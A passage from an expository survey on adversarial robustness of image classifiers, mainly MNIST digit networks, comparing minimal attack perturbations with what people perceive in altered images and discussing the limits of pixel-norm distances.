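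This design limits what a small change can do. Suppose that the decoder for 1 can produce an image at an L2 distance of 2 from a given 1, while the closest image the decoder for 6 can produce is at a distance of 6. A change of size ε can increase the first distance to at most 2 + ε and reduce the second to no less than 6 − ε. If we ignore the code penalties, no change smaller than 2 can change the classification from 1 to 6. A standard network has no such built-in limit, because its layers can amplify a small change.

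Schott and colleagues used a version of this argument that includes the penalties to prove that, on average, fooling the classifier takes an L2 change of at least 0.69, or 0.60 for the rounded version. The best earlier lower bound they cite, for a network with similar accuracy, was 0.48. The attacks give a median of 2.3, so the typical true minimum is probably in the wide range between 0.69 and 2.3.

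The attacks may well have missed smaller changes that would fool the classifier. It runs a search for every image, which blocks the usual gradients, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give it an unfair advantage. To compensate, they designed an attack specifically for this classifier. The attack moves the image in steps of 1% towards the best drawing of the runner-up digit until the answer changes, then shrinks the change as far as possible. Alone, it found a median change of 2.7, which is worse than the 2.4 found by a version of DeepFool with estimated gradients.

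The classifier's weak result is under L-infinity, where accuracy falls to 8% at a limit of 0.3, because its score uses squared distance. Changing every pixel by 0.23, the median, gives an L2 distance of 0.23 × 28 = 6.4, far more than the classifier can tolerate. People can see through an even grey haze without much trouble, but this classifier has to match the haze using an image of a digit.

Schott and colleagues write that most of the digits altered by L2 perturbations have moved strongly towards the point where people would hesitate between the two classes, though elsewhere in the paper they say only "many". This is their own judgement of the images. With 99% accuracy, the classifier comes close to meeting their criterion for solving MNIST.

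### Similar and dissimilar pairs

An untargeted search tends to end at a digit that resembles the original, so the ambiguous images from analysis by synthesis may mostly show similar pairs, such as 4 and 9. These images are good evidence that the classifier puts the boundary between those digits in roughly the right place. They don't show how it treats dissimilar digits, such as 1 and 6, which Schott and colleagues didn't measure.

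The distance argument gives some reason to expect larger changes between dissimilar digits. The worse the decoder for 6 is at drawing anything close to a given 1, the larger the guaranteed minimum change. But the distance is calculated pixel by pixel. If a 1 sits a few pixels to one side and the decoder for 1 can't draw it in that position, the distance to the closest 1 it can draw grows, even though the digit looks the same to a person.

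*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses untargeted attacks for MNIST because defending is harder when any wrong answer counts. For ImageNet it prefers targeted attacks, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. The same reasoning applies to mistaking a 4 for a 9, since the two digits look alike.

The results that are broken down by digit pair come from networks with no adversarial training. Papernot and colleagues published shaded grids showing the success rate and the average share of pixels changed for all 90 pairs. Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, also calculated average L2 distances by source and target. They conclude that training settings affect how well a network resists attack but can't prevent adversarial examples on their own. Carlini and colleagues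 also found the exact minimum perturbations for every target, but their published results are averages.

The full-size network of Mądry and colleagues, Deep Defense and analysis by synthesis are the classifiers that might pass the digit test, but none of the papers that report their robustness breaks the distances down by pair of digits. The papers therefore don't provide the comparison the test requires, between the distance for changing a 1 to a 7 and the distance for changing a 1 to a 6.

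The measurements would not be hard to define. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines the probability that an attack succeeds for a single source and target, for one target averaged over all sources, and for all pairs together. It gives every class equal weight, so common classes don't dominate the result. Measuring the single-pair probability at several limits on perturbation size would give the distribution of the smallest perturbations that make a classifier label a 1 as a 6.

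### Later classifiers

Training against one norm usually leaves a digit network vulnerable to attacks under the others. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) measured this on 1,000 test images. The table below gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly, counting any wrong digit as an error. An L1 limit of 10 lets an attacker fill ten blank pixels or spread the same amount of ink over more pixels. MSD trains a single network against all three norms.

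| Training | L-infinity, limit 0.3 | L2, limit 2.0 | L1, limit 10 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L-infinity | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Against L2 | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Against L1 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| MSD | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

The network trained against L-infinity alone does very well against L-infinity attacks but very poorly in the next two columns. A person's reading of a 1 shouldn't depend so much on whether it has faint grey or a few specks added to it, so MSD's even results are closer to the human-like behavior the digit test is meant to detect. However, MSD scores nearly 28 percentage points lower than the first network under L-infinity.

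The same comparison lists analysis by synthesis at no more than 8% against all attacks, and the rounded version at no more than 39%. Its L2 figures for the two classifiers, 80% and 39%, aren't directly comparable with the table's results at a limit of 2.0, because Schott and colleagues measured them at 1.5. Even so, by 2019 adversarial training had produced a digit network with more even protection than analysis by synthesis. The scores don't show whether that network's altered digits look any more like the target.

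Another approach is the L2-nonexpansive network, whose outputs for two images can't be further apart than the images themselves. A small change to a 1 therefore can't grow as it passes through the layers. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* reports that such networks withstood strong attacks and took more noise to fool than the network of Mądry and colleagues. On the 0 described earlier, the attack on the nonexpansive network ran for a million iterations. This limit on the outputs protects against small L2 changes of every kind, but it doesn't by itself make the network classify digits by their strokes.

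Other work supports the generative approach. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) compared several designs at about the same time as Schott and colleagues and found that generative classifiers were generally more robust on MNIST than networks that go straight from image to label. Design details mattered considerably, so learning to generate digits isn't enough on its own to make a classifier robust. The approach also gave consistent results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, whereas a preliminary version of analysis by synthesis reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

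Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are the natural successors to those small autoencoders. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes work that turns them into generative classifiers, much as Schott and colleagues did with one autoencoder per digit. Its own method instead uses diffusion models to help train an ordinary classifier, which consistently improved robustness on photographs. The leading robust classifiers still relied on adversarial training.

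*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal features of existing diffusion models. These classifiers needed very little computation and were meaningfully robust, but they were less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks on both ordinary and altered photographs. Neither paper tested digits.

None of these later results shows a digit classifier that clearly meets the criterion of Schott and colleagues, which requires 99% accuracy and altered digits that people find ambiguous. The later work on MNIST mostly reports robustness scores. The 2018 classifier by Schott and colleagues remains the strongest candidate, but its L2 distances may be overestimates, and nobody has reported them for dissimilar pairs.

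## What people see in the altered images

Most judgements so far about how altered digits look come from the researchers who made them. Schott and colleagues, for example, judged that the digits that fool their analysis-by-synthesis classifier look ambiguous. A few experiments have asked other people. In those that used digits, people mostly still chose the original digit when a standard network misclassified the image. None of these digit experiments measured the smallest change that makes people see a different digit, so the best evidence on how small a change can alter the class people choose comes from photographs.

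### Images that split two classifiers

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) compared nine MNIST classifiers by making images on which two of them disagree. If classifier A labels an image a 7 and classifier B labels it a 3, people can't agree with both, so their answer counts against at least one.

The search starts from random grey noise and adjusts the pixels to raise a score. Each classifier gives every digit its own probability between 0 and 1, and the ten probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so a classifier can find two digits in an image or none. When A should find a 7 and B a 3, the score for an image x is:

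$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(7),\;\;1-p_A(3),\;\;p_B(3),\;\;1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

The score is high only if all four numbers are high. Suppose A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.02 to 3, while B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.15 to 7. The four numbers are then 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.85, and the score is the lowest of them, 0.85. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75. They ran the search for all 90 ordered pairs of digits and all 36 pairs of classifiers.

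Five of the nine classifiers were networks that go straight from image to label, with either no adversarial training or adversarial training against L-infinity changes. A sixth was adversarially trained against L2 changes. The other three classify an image by how well each digit accounts for it. One is the analysis-by-synthesis classifier of Schott and colleagues. Another redraws the image once for each digit and compares the results. The last, a Gaussian kernel density estimator, scores each digit by how close the image is, pixel by pixel, to all the training examples of that digit.

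When the search made images for two ordinary networks to classify as different digits, the results were usually meaningless to people, although each network classified them with high confidence. One of these networks had also been trained on letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs, all labelled as non-digits, but it still classified the meaningless images as digits. Images made with the L2-trained network showed traces of a digit, usually the one chosen by that network. When the search paired any of these networks with one of the three classifiers that account for the whole image, the result was almost always a recognisable digit, and it matched the one chosen by the whole-image classifier.

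To check these impressions, Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 of the images, 20 for each pair of classifiers, along with 100 ordinary test digits. People rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100%. The researchers then correlated each person's 8,200 ratings with each classifier's probabilities.

Analysis by synthesis predicted people's ratings best. The density estimator, the redrawing classifier and the L2-trained network came next, and the remaining five did significantly worse. The network trained against L-infinity changes was among those five, which fits its poor results under other norms. No classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other 29 people did. On the ordinary digits alone, analysis by synthesis and the density estimator did worse than the networks that map an image directly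 to a label.

This method doesn't need a pixel norm. In an ordinary attack, the experimenter limits the change under some norm and assumes, instead of asking people, that it is too small to alter the correct answer. Here the two classifiers are certain to disagree, however far the image is from any real digit, and people only have to judge the finished image. The method also exposes a weak search, because a failed search produces no image, rather than a large distance that makes the classifier look more human-like.

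Analysis by synthesis kept its advantage when the search started from real 3s, 7s and 8s. For pairs of standard networks, the resulting images still looked like the starting digit, because very small changes were enough to make the networks disagree.

The method supports analysis by synthesis as the most human-like of these nine classifiers, but it doesn't measure how much a 1 has to change before that classifier, or a person, answers 6. The ranking also pools all the digit pairs. The density estimator's high rank is a reason for caution about MNIST, because that classifier only compares pixels. In a second experiment, with 60 people and small colour photographs, the density estimator came last of seven classifiers. Comparing pixels probably works well on MNIST because its makers centred and scaled the digits.

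### Naming, comparing and rating altered digits

The digit test requires people's answers to altered images of real digits. Harding and colleagues collected such answers from 600 people in two experiments of 300 each. One experiment used the targeted attack of Papernot and colleagues, which makes large changes to a limited number of pixels. The other used the untargeted single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which changes every pixel's value by the same amount.

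Each person did 70 trials of each of three tasks, with no time limit. They named a single digit, said whether two images showed the same digit, and rated the similarity of two images from 0 to 10. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the first two tasks.

| Task | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Name an unaltered digit | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Name an altered digit | 94.2% | 82.7% |
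| Match an altered digit with its original | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Tell an altered digit from a real example of the network's answer | 99.7% | 94.8% |

The comparison in the bottom row is close to the one in the digit test. A network had put the altered digit in the same class as the real example beside it, but people nearly always said the two were different digits.

The targeted changes added up to 54 on average, where turning one blank pixel to full ink counts as 1, so their average L2 size was at most √54, or about 7.3. The untargeted changes added up to 296, or about 0.38 per pixel, which is an L2 size of 0.38 × 28 = 10.6. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 size of 1.76 to move a standard network to a random target. People therefore usually kept their answer under changes several times as large as those that alter a standard network's answer.

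Both attacks used changes chosen for their effect on a network, so the human minimum may not be above 7 or 10. A smaller change that drew a loop in the right place might affect people more.

The untargeted changes made people misread about 17% of the digits, compared with 2% of the unaltered ones. The published error rates don't show whether people who made a mistake chose the same digit as the network. If they did, the change would have pushed them towards that digit, but if their mistakes were spread over many digits, the grey noise had probably just made the original harder to read. An experimenter running the digit test should record which digit each person chooses, because only the answer 6 counts towards the human minimum from 1 to 6.

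People clearly noticed the changes. In the targeted experiment, the similarity rating between an altered digit and its original fell by 0.021 for each unit of total change, or about 1.8 points out of 10 between the smallest change (14) and the largest (100). The size of the change didn't significantly predict whether people named the digit correctly. People can notice a change and still give the same answer, so similarity ratings can't replace asking them which digit they see.

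### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 100 digits that Papernot and colleagues had altered. They told people that a machine had misread each digit and asked them to pick the machine's answer from the nine digits other than the original. Of the 164 people analyzed, 89% picked the machine's answer more often than chance would predict, and 73% of the images had their machine answer picked more often than chance would predict.

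Average agreement between people and the network was weak. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated from the same data that people matched the network on 16% of the digits, against 11% for random guessing.

Both figures can be correct because the number of people above chance doesn't measure how far above chance each of them was. With 100 digits and nine options, a random guesser gets about 11 matches, so anyone with 12 or more is above chance. If every person had a 16% chance of matching on each digit, about 89% of them, the published figure, would get at least 12 matches. About 43% of random guessers would also get at least 12.

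The same problem affected another experiment, in which people chose among 48 labels for strange images that a photograph-classifying network had labelled confidently. By Zhou and Firestone's count, nearly 90% of people agreed with the network. But on average, people chose the network's label for about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance, and none of the 335 people agreed with it on as many as half.

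An average of 16% still suggests that the altered digits contain a little information about the target that people can use when they have to give an answer. Some of the added ink presumably lies where the target digit has a stroke. But Zhou and Firestone doubt that people spontaneously recognised most of the images in their experiments. They compare the effect to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog without taking it for one. The digit test depends on what people take the image for, which the design of this experiment prevented them from reporting.

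Dujmović and colleagues also ran five new experiments. One used images that an evolutionary search had built, without starting from a digit, to get confident answers from an MNIST network. They asked 198 people to pick one of the ten digits. Agreement with the network was slightly above chance for images with regular patterns and indistinguishable from chance for images resembling noise. For similar images made to fool photograph classifiers, agreement averaged 26% across both types, with chance at 10%.

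People's answers also depend on the options they are given. When the researchers offered the network's label for a strange image beside three random labels, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the three alternatives shared some visible feature with the image, such as an orange curve, that fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. An experiment with digits would make the equivalent mistake if it showed people an altered 1 and let them choose only between 6 and 4, and offering all ten digits avoids this.

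Fooling many networks didn't make an image more convincing to people. In one experiment, at least nine out of ten photograph classifiers gave each image the same label. Any two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives were plausible. Transfer between networks is therefore poor evidence that a pattern matters to people.

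### Small changes that work on people

All the altered digits in these experiments came from attacks on standard networks. If changing what people see takes a different kind of alteration, these attacks will rarely find it, and people's perception will seem more stable than it is. Experimenters can't run a gradient search on a person, but they can run one on a network that resembles people more closely and then show people the resulting images.

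Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) did this with photographs in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used four versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. One was standard, and the other three were adversarially trained with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. Each photograph had 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. The largest possible L2 distance between two images of this size is 388, and the typical distance between two real photographs was about 130.

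The researchers focused on changes of up to 30. They estimated that random changes of this size don't affect how people categorise a photograph. A change of 30 spread evenly across the image moves each colour value by about 0.077, or 20 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This is visible as noise, but the animal is still easy to recognise.

Their experiment went as follows:

1. Choose a photograph from one of nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.
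2. Use projected gradient descent on one of the four networks to find a change within a set L2 limit. The change either moves the network away from the correct category or moves it towards a chosen one.
3. Show the altered photograph to a person for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen.
4. Ask the person to choose one of the nine categories, with the buttons in a new random order each time.

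The study had 119 online participants, and at least two of them judged each image in the analysis. The researchers used simple trials with circles and triangles to measure how often each person answered carelessly, and corrected for this.

Changes from the standard network had very little effect on people's answers. With changes of size 30 from the network trained with a limit of 3, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. The network trained with a limit of 1 matched people less well, and changes of the same size from the network trained with a limit of 10 disrupted their answers less. At least by this measure, more adversarial training doesn't steadily bring a network closer to people.

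The targeted results matter more for a test that moves a 1 to a 6. At a size of 30, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. The starting image made little difference. The rate was 51% for photographs of the same animals from another source, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for pure noise, although the altered noise often looked unconvincing.

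Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending each photograph with a real one from the target category. Up to a size of 30, blending had no targeted effect. They estimated that people would start choosing the target more than 10% of the time at a size of 47 for blends, but at 9 for changes guided by the network trained with a limit of 3. If digits behave at all like photographs, the upper bound from blending a 1 into a real 6 could be several times too high.

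The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second network trained in the same way as the guide. In the terms of the digit test, this is a ratio of about 0.5. The ratio is rough because the researchers optimised the changes for the guide, so smaller changes might have been enough for the second network or for people. It is still far closer to 1 than the ratio for the standard network, whose changes hardly affected people.

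The experiment was limited to nine categories, all of them animals, and making a dog look like a crab may be easier than making it look like a lorry. People also saw each image only briefly, though the disruption was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. With a success rate of 60%, many images didn't reach their target. Gaziv and colleagues say they don't know whether every photograph can be made to look like every category with a small change.

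Whether people made a mistake is also debatable. If an altered image has a frog's eyes and mouth over a dog's face, someone who answers "frog" is reporting what the picture shows. This hardly matters for the digit test, because the human minimum depends only on the answer people give.

### Short glimpses and faint nudges

In earlier work, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tried to fool people with altered photographs by giving them very little time to look (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). They altered the photographs to fool ten networks at once. A layer in front of each network blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. In the main comparison, the changes had an L-infinity size of 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, about an eighth of the full range.

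The researchers had 38 people decide between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps its size and general texture but destroys its effect on networks.

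People made more mistakes with the optimised changes than with the upside-down ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, in which the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

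People could make more mistakes on altered images because the change had hidden something important. To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues also showed photographs that belonged to neither category, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks would see a dog, and still made people choose between cat and dog. The changes to these photographs were slightly larger, with an L-infinity size of 40. People chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. The changes therefore pushed people towards the targeted category, but only when they had almost no time to look. The researchers judged that someone with unlimited time would generally give the same answer for the altered image as for the original.

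The later study, by Veerabadran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions, removed the time limit. The researchers showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. They limited the change in any colour value to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. In one experiment, they altered a photograph of an omelette towards "cat" in one version and towards another category in the other. They sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat, and at other times which looked more like the other category.

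Nearly 400 people took part in each of three such experiments. Across the four sizes of change, they chose the version the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Even changes of 2 steps had a reliable effect. In the experiment with two target categories, people chose the expected version 52% of the time at that size, while a network not used to make the changes did so 85.3% of the time. People answered the two questions differently for the same pair of pictures, so they weren't just picking the more distorted one.

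In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, and they still saw an omelette. When people had to categorise a single altered image, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps. The experiments show that people are slightly sensitive to the patterns that mislead networks, but the results don't lower the human minimum, because hardly anyone changed their answer about what the picture showed.

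The changes to these images and to those of Gaziv and colleagues are fairly similar in size. A shift of 16 steps is at most 0.063 per colour value, and an L2 change of 30 in Gaziv's photographs averages 0.077. The 16-step shift barely affected people's answers, while Gaziv's change overturned about 90% of them. The tasks differed, but the networks used to design the changes probably explain most of the gap, since changes designed with Gaziv's own standard network also failed to alter people's answers. The amount of change people seem to need before they see another category therefore depends heavily on which network the experimenter uses.

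### Fragile neurons in monkeys

Recordings in monkeys gave one reason to expect small changes to work on people. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, developed a way to aim adversarial changes directly at neurons in the visual system. They found that the neurons were about as sensitive to such changes as the units of existing adversarially trained networks. This challenges the common belief that copying the brain's representations would make a network robust.

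Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, accept the recordings but dispute what they mean for perception. They give the example of a neuron that responded most strongly to pressure gauges and then, after a minor change to the images, to dogs. They assume that the monkey itself wasn't fooled. If so, no single neuron of this kind determines what the monkey sees, and the category must depend on many neurons together. A system can be robust even though its parts are fragile, because errors in different parts can cancel out.

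Their objection is sound for the recordings. Gaziv and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the monkey study, later filled the gap by asking people for their answers. They found that people do change their answer after fairly small changes to an image, though people needed about twice as much change as a comparable network. The recordings are therefore a useful hint, but they can't provide the human minimum in the digit test, because that minimum depends on the answer a person gives.

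### How far apart distant classes are

Stanislav Fort, a co-author of the 2026 paper by Salvatore and colleagues, claims that no such small changes exist for people in general. Whether the photographs contradict him depends on what counts as small. Researchers commonly attack photograph classifiers with L2 changes of 3 or less. No change of that size in these experiments came close to making people see a different category, which fits Fort's claim well. But with changes of 30, still less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, Gaziv and colleagues got people to see a chosen category most of the time. The networks made these changes without any input from the participants, so the changes weren't tailored to individuals.

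Failing to find a change that works can't prove Fort's claim, because a network that resembled people more closely might produce smaller changes that work. Gaziv and colleagues expect better models to exist, because their own still don't fully match people.

The digit test relies on the assumption that people need a large change to see a 1 as a 6. The photographs support this if "large" means much larger than the changes that fool a standard network, but they don't support the stronger idea that an image must be changed most of the way into another before a person's answer changes. A change of 30 is about 23% of the typical distance between photographs. The same share of the full redraw from 1 to 6 in the calculator digits would be 0.23 × 7.35, or about 1.7, which is almost the same as Carlini and Wagner's 1.76 for a standard network.

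If the human minimum were that low, a standard network could get a ratio near 1 while its altered 1s still looked like 1s. There are good reasons to doubt that the percentage carries over to digits, though only an experiment on digits can settle the question. A photograph has texture almost everywhere that a search can reshape into fur or scales, whereas a 1 is a single stroke on a blank background, so any loop has to be added as new ink. However, faint ink is easy to see on a blank background, which might lower the human minimum.

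This uncertainty affects the ratio, but not the verdict on an image that a network classifies as a 6 and people see as a 1. If an experimenter uses a full redraw or a blend to estimate the smallest change that would make people switch their answer, they may fail a network for switching early when people would have switched at the same point.

The method of Gaziv and colleagues could provide a better figure. An experimenter could use several robust digit classifiers, such as analysis by synthesis and the MSD network, to alter images of 1s towards 6 at a range of L2 sizes, then ask people which of the ten digits they see. The smallest change that made most people answer 6 would be an upper bound on the human minimum for that image, and probably a much tighter one than a blend can give.

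## Why pixel distance is a poor measure of perceived difference

The digit test measures both distances with a norm, which compares images pixel by pixel, while people see digits as strokes. A change that people barely notice can therefore have a large norm, and a change that produces a new digit can have a small one.

Shifting a digit slightly can produce a larger L2 change than turning it into another digit. A square-cornered 5 that is 20 pixels tall, with strokes two pixels thick, has one unbroken run of ink in each row. Moving it two pixels to the right therefore blanks two pixels and fills two others in every row. This changes 80 pixels completely, an L2 change of √80, or about 8.9, but the digit is still plainly the same 5. Closing the gap at the lower left of the original 5 with a stroke two pixels wide and seven long turns it into a 6, but changes only 14 pixels, an L2 change of about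 3.7. Under L-infinity, both changes have a size of 1.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small Lp distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. To show that it isn't necessary, they cite small colour photographs that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. The photographs still looked much the same, but at least 3,010 of their 3,072 colour values had changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.8.

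### What people see within the usual limits

To show that a small norm isn't sufficient, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people in total. Each person chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered only to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount to mislead people as well. The networks had been adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

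| Images and norm | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 4.9% and 4.5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The second group saw digits altered with the attack of Papernot and colleagues, limited to 15% of the pixels. For the third group, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. These edits averaged 4.5% of the image, or about 35 pixels, slightly fewer than the attack used. For every hand-edited image, people's most common answer differed from the original digit. People were nearly as confident about the hand-edited digits (4.19 out of 5) as about the group they named most confidently (4.47).

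The photographs are weaker evidence. The researchers made both altered sets with gradient searches, starting one from an image with a high score on a similarity index and the other from an image with a low score. People's confidence in the second set fell to about 3 out of 5. Many of those changes may therefore have made the picture hard to read without making it look like something else. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 was also too high to keep the changes imperceptible, since even the ordinary attack lowered people's performance by 12 percentage points.

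### Invariance-based adversarial examples

The hand-edited digits also made the network abandon its original answer, so they aren't invariance-based adversarial examples, in which people change their answer and the network doesn't. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* introduced a way to make candidates for MNIST without consulting any network. The same five researchers extended the work in a later paper, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The L0 version works as follows:

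1. Take a test image, such as an 8.
2. Collect training images of the other digits and make copies that people should still read the same way, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%.
3. Find the copy that is closest to the 8. In the published example it is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the range from blank to ink, and group them into clusters.
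5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates. In the example, only one cluster matters to which digit it is, and the other two are superficial.
6. Use a generative model to estimate how plausible each candidate is as an example of a digit, and keep the best. Dropping the superficial clusters halves the number of changed pixels on average.
7. Ask people to name the result. If they give a new digit, show the image to the networks.

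The simpler L-infinity version pairs each digit with a suitable target image and moves every pixel by up to 0.3 towards its value in that image.

Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They gave a new label to 55% of the L0 images, which differed from the originals by 25.9 pixels on average, and to 21% of the L-infinity images. The published counts leave the meaning of the 55% unclear. According to *Exploiting Excessive Invariance*, at least 70% of viewers chose the same new digit for 48 of the 100 L0 images, kept the original for 34, and reached no consensus on 18. The 55% therefore seems to include every image whose most common answer was new. Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images under the 70% rule but give the same 34 and 18 for the other categories, which would bring the total to 107.

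Raising the L-infinity limit to 0.4 increased the success rate to 37%. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand, people relabelled 26% of them at a limit of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

In the first paper, robust classifiers agreed with people on at most 58% of the relabelled L0 images and at most 5% (one of 21) of the relabelled L-infinity images. The undefended network did no better, at 54% and 0%, so these figures don't show that the defences caused the low agreement. The undefended network in the later paper, a ResNet-18, agreed with people much more often. The table shows how often each classifier gave the same new digit as people.

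| Classifier | L0 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Defence designed for L0 changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The analysis-by-synthesis model predicted people's ratings best in the study by Golan and colleagues, but here its classifications matched people's less often than an ordinary network's did. Its reputation as the most human-like digit classifier therefore depends partly on which images people judge.

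### The trade-off

Tramèr and colleagues explain why robustness under a pixel norm can have this cost. They call a distance "aligned" with people if, for every image x, all images that people give the same label are closer to x than any image they label differently:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2)\quad\text{whenever } H(x_1)=H(x)\neq H(x_2)$$

The square 5 shows that L2 distance doesn't match perceived difference, because the shifted 5 is 8.9 away and the 6 is only 3.7 away. If training makes a network keep its answer for every L2 change of up to 9, the network will classify the shifted 5 correctly but misclassify the 6 as a 5. With a limit of 3, it can classify the 6 correctly, but the limit doesn't guarantee the right answer for the shifted 5. No single limit guarantees both answers, so a network that gets both right must have learned to do so from something other than the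 limit.

They also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as classifying perfectly. Given such a distance, one could classify any new image correctly by storing one example of each digit and choosing the digit of the closest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance in which two images are 0 apart if they have the same label and 1 apart if they don't.

The digit test doesn't need a measure that is aligned in this sense, because perceived similarity isn't aligned either. A 1 with a long flag can look more like a 7 than like a bare vertical 1. A good measure of how different two digits look therefore needn't solve the classification problem, and this proof doesn't rule one out. But such a measure wouldn't remove the trade-off for someone training a network with one fixed limit.

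The researchers then measured the trade-off by training networks of Mądry and colleagues' design with L-infinity limits from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with higher limits matched people's labels for the relabelled images less often, and even limits below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat. This is better evidence than the table because the networks differed only in their training. The training also did harm beyond its limit, where it gave almost no protection. A network trained at 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy against ordinary attacks of size 0.3, yet it was worse than an undefended network at recognising digits that people had relabelled after changes of that size.

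A mathematical guarantee that a network's label will stay the same doesn't help if the limit on pixel changes is too large. Another team had proved that its network keeps the correct test label on at least 87% of MNIST images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images altered automatically by that amount, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's answers only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it matched people's answers 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the correct label never changes within the limit.

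Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST's centred and scaled digits vary so little that even an unlimited number of them might never include the altered ones. Some patterns in MNIST are also predictive and very hard to disturb. For example, the number of pixels above half intensity is a fairly good clue to an 8, and remains so after L-infinity changes of 0.4, but a person wouldn't identify an 8 that way. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the robust networks agree with people more often, though those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than the undefended network.

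### When a larger distance is a worse result

A larger minimal perturbation can mean that a network is less like a person. Once the network's minimal perturbation, d_M, exceeds the human one, d_H, any further increase takes the network further from human vision, even though it would rank higher for robustness.

This may already have happened to the rounded version of analysis by synthesis. Its median L0 distance of 36 pixels was the largest of the six classifiers that Schott and colleagues compared, but people relabelled the successful L0 images after a median change of 25 pixels. The plain version had a smaller median distance, 22 pixels, but agreed with people more often (58% of the time, against 47% for the rounded version). The comparison is rough, because the attacks may have missed smaller changes that would fool the classifier, and the 25-pixel median excludes images that people didn't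 relabel.

Adding the other strokes of a 4 to a clear 1 at 49% of full ink makes people see a 4 with some pale strokes. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white erases the added strokes, so it still labels the image a 1.

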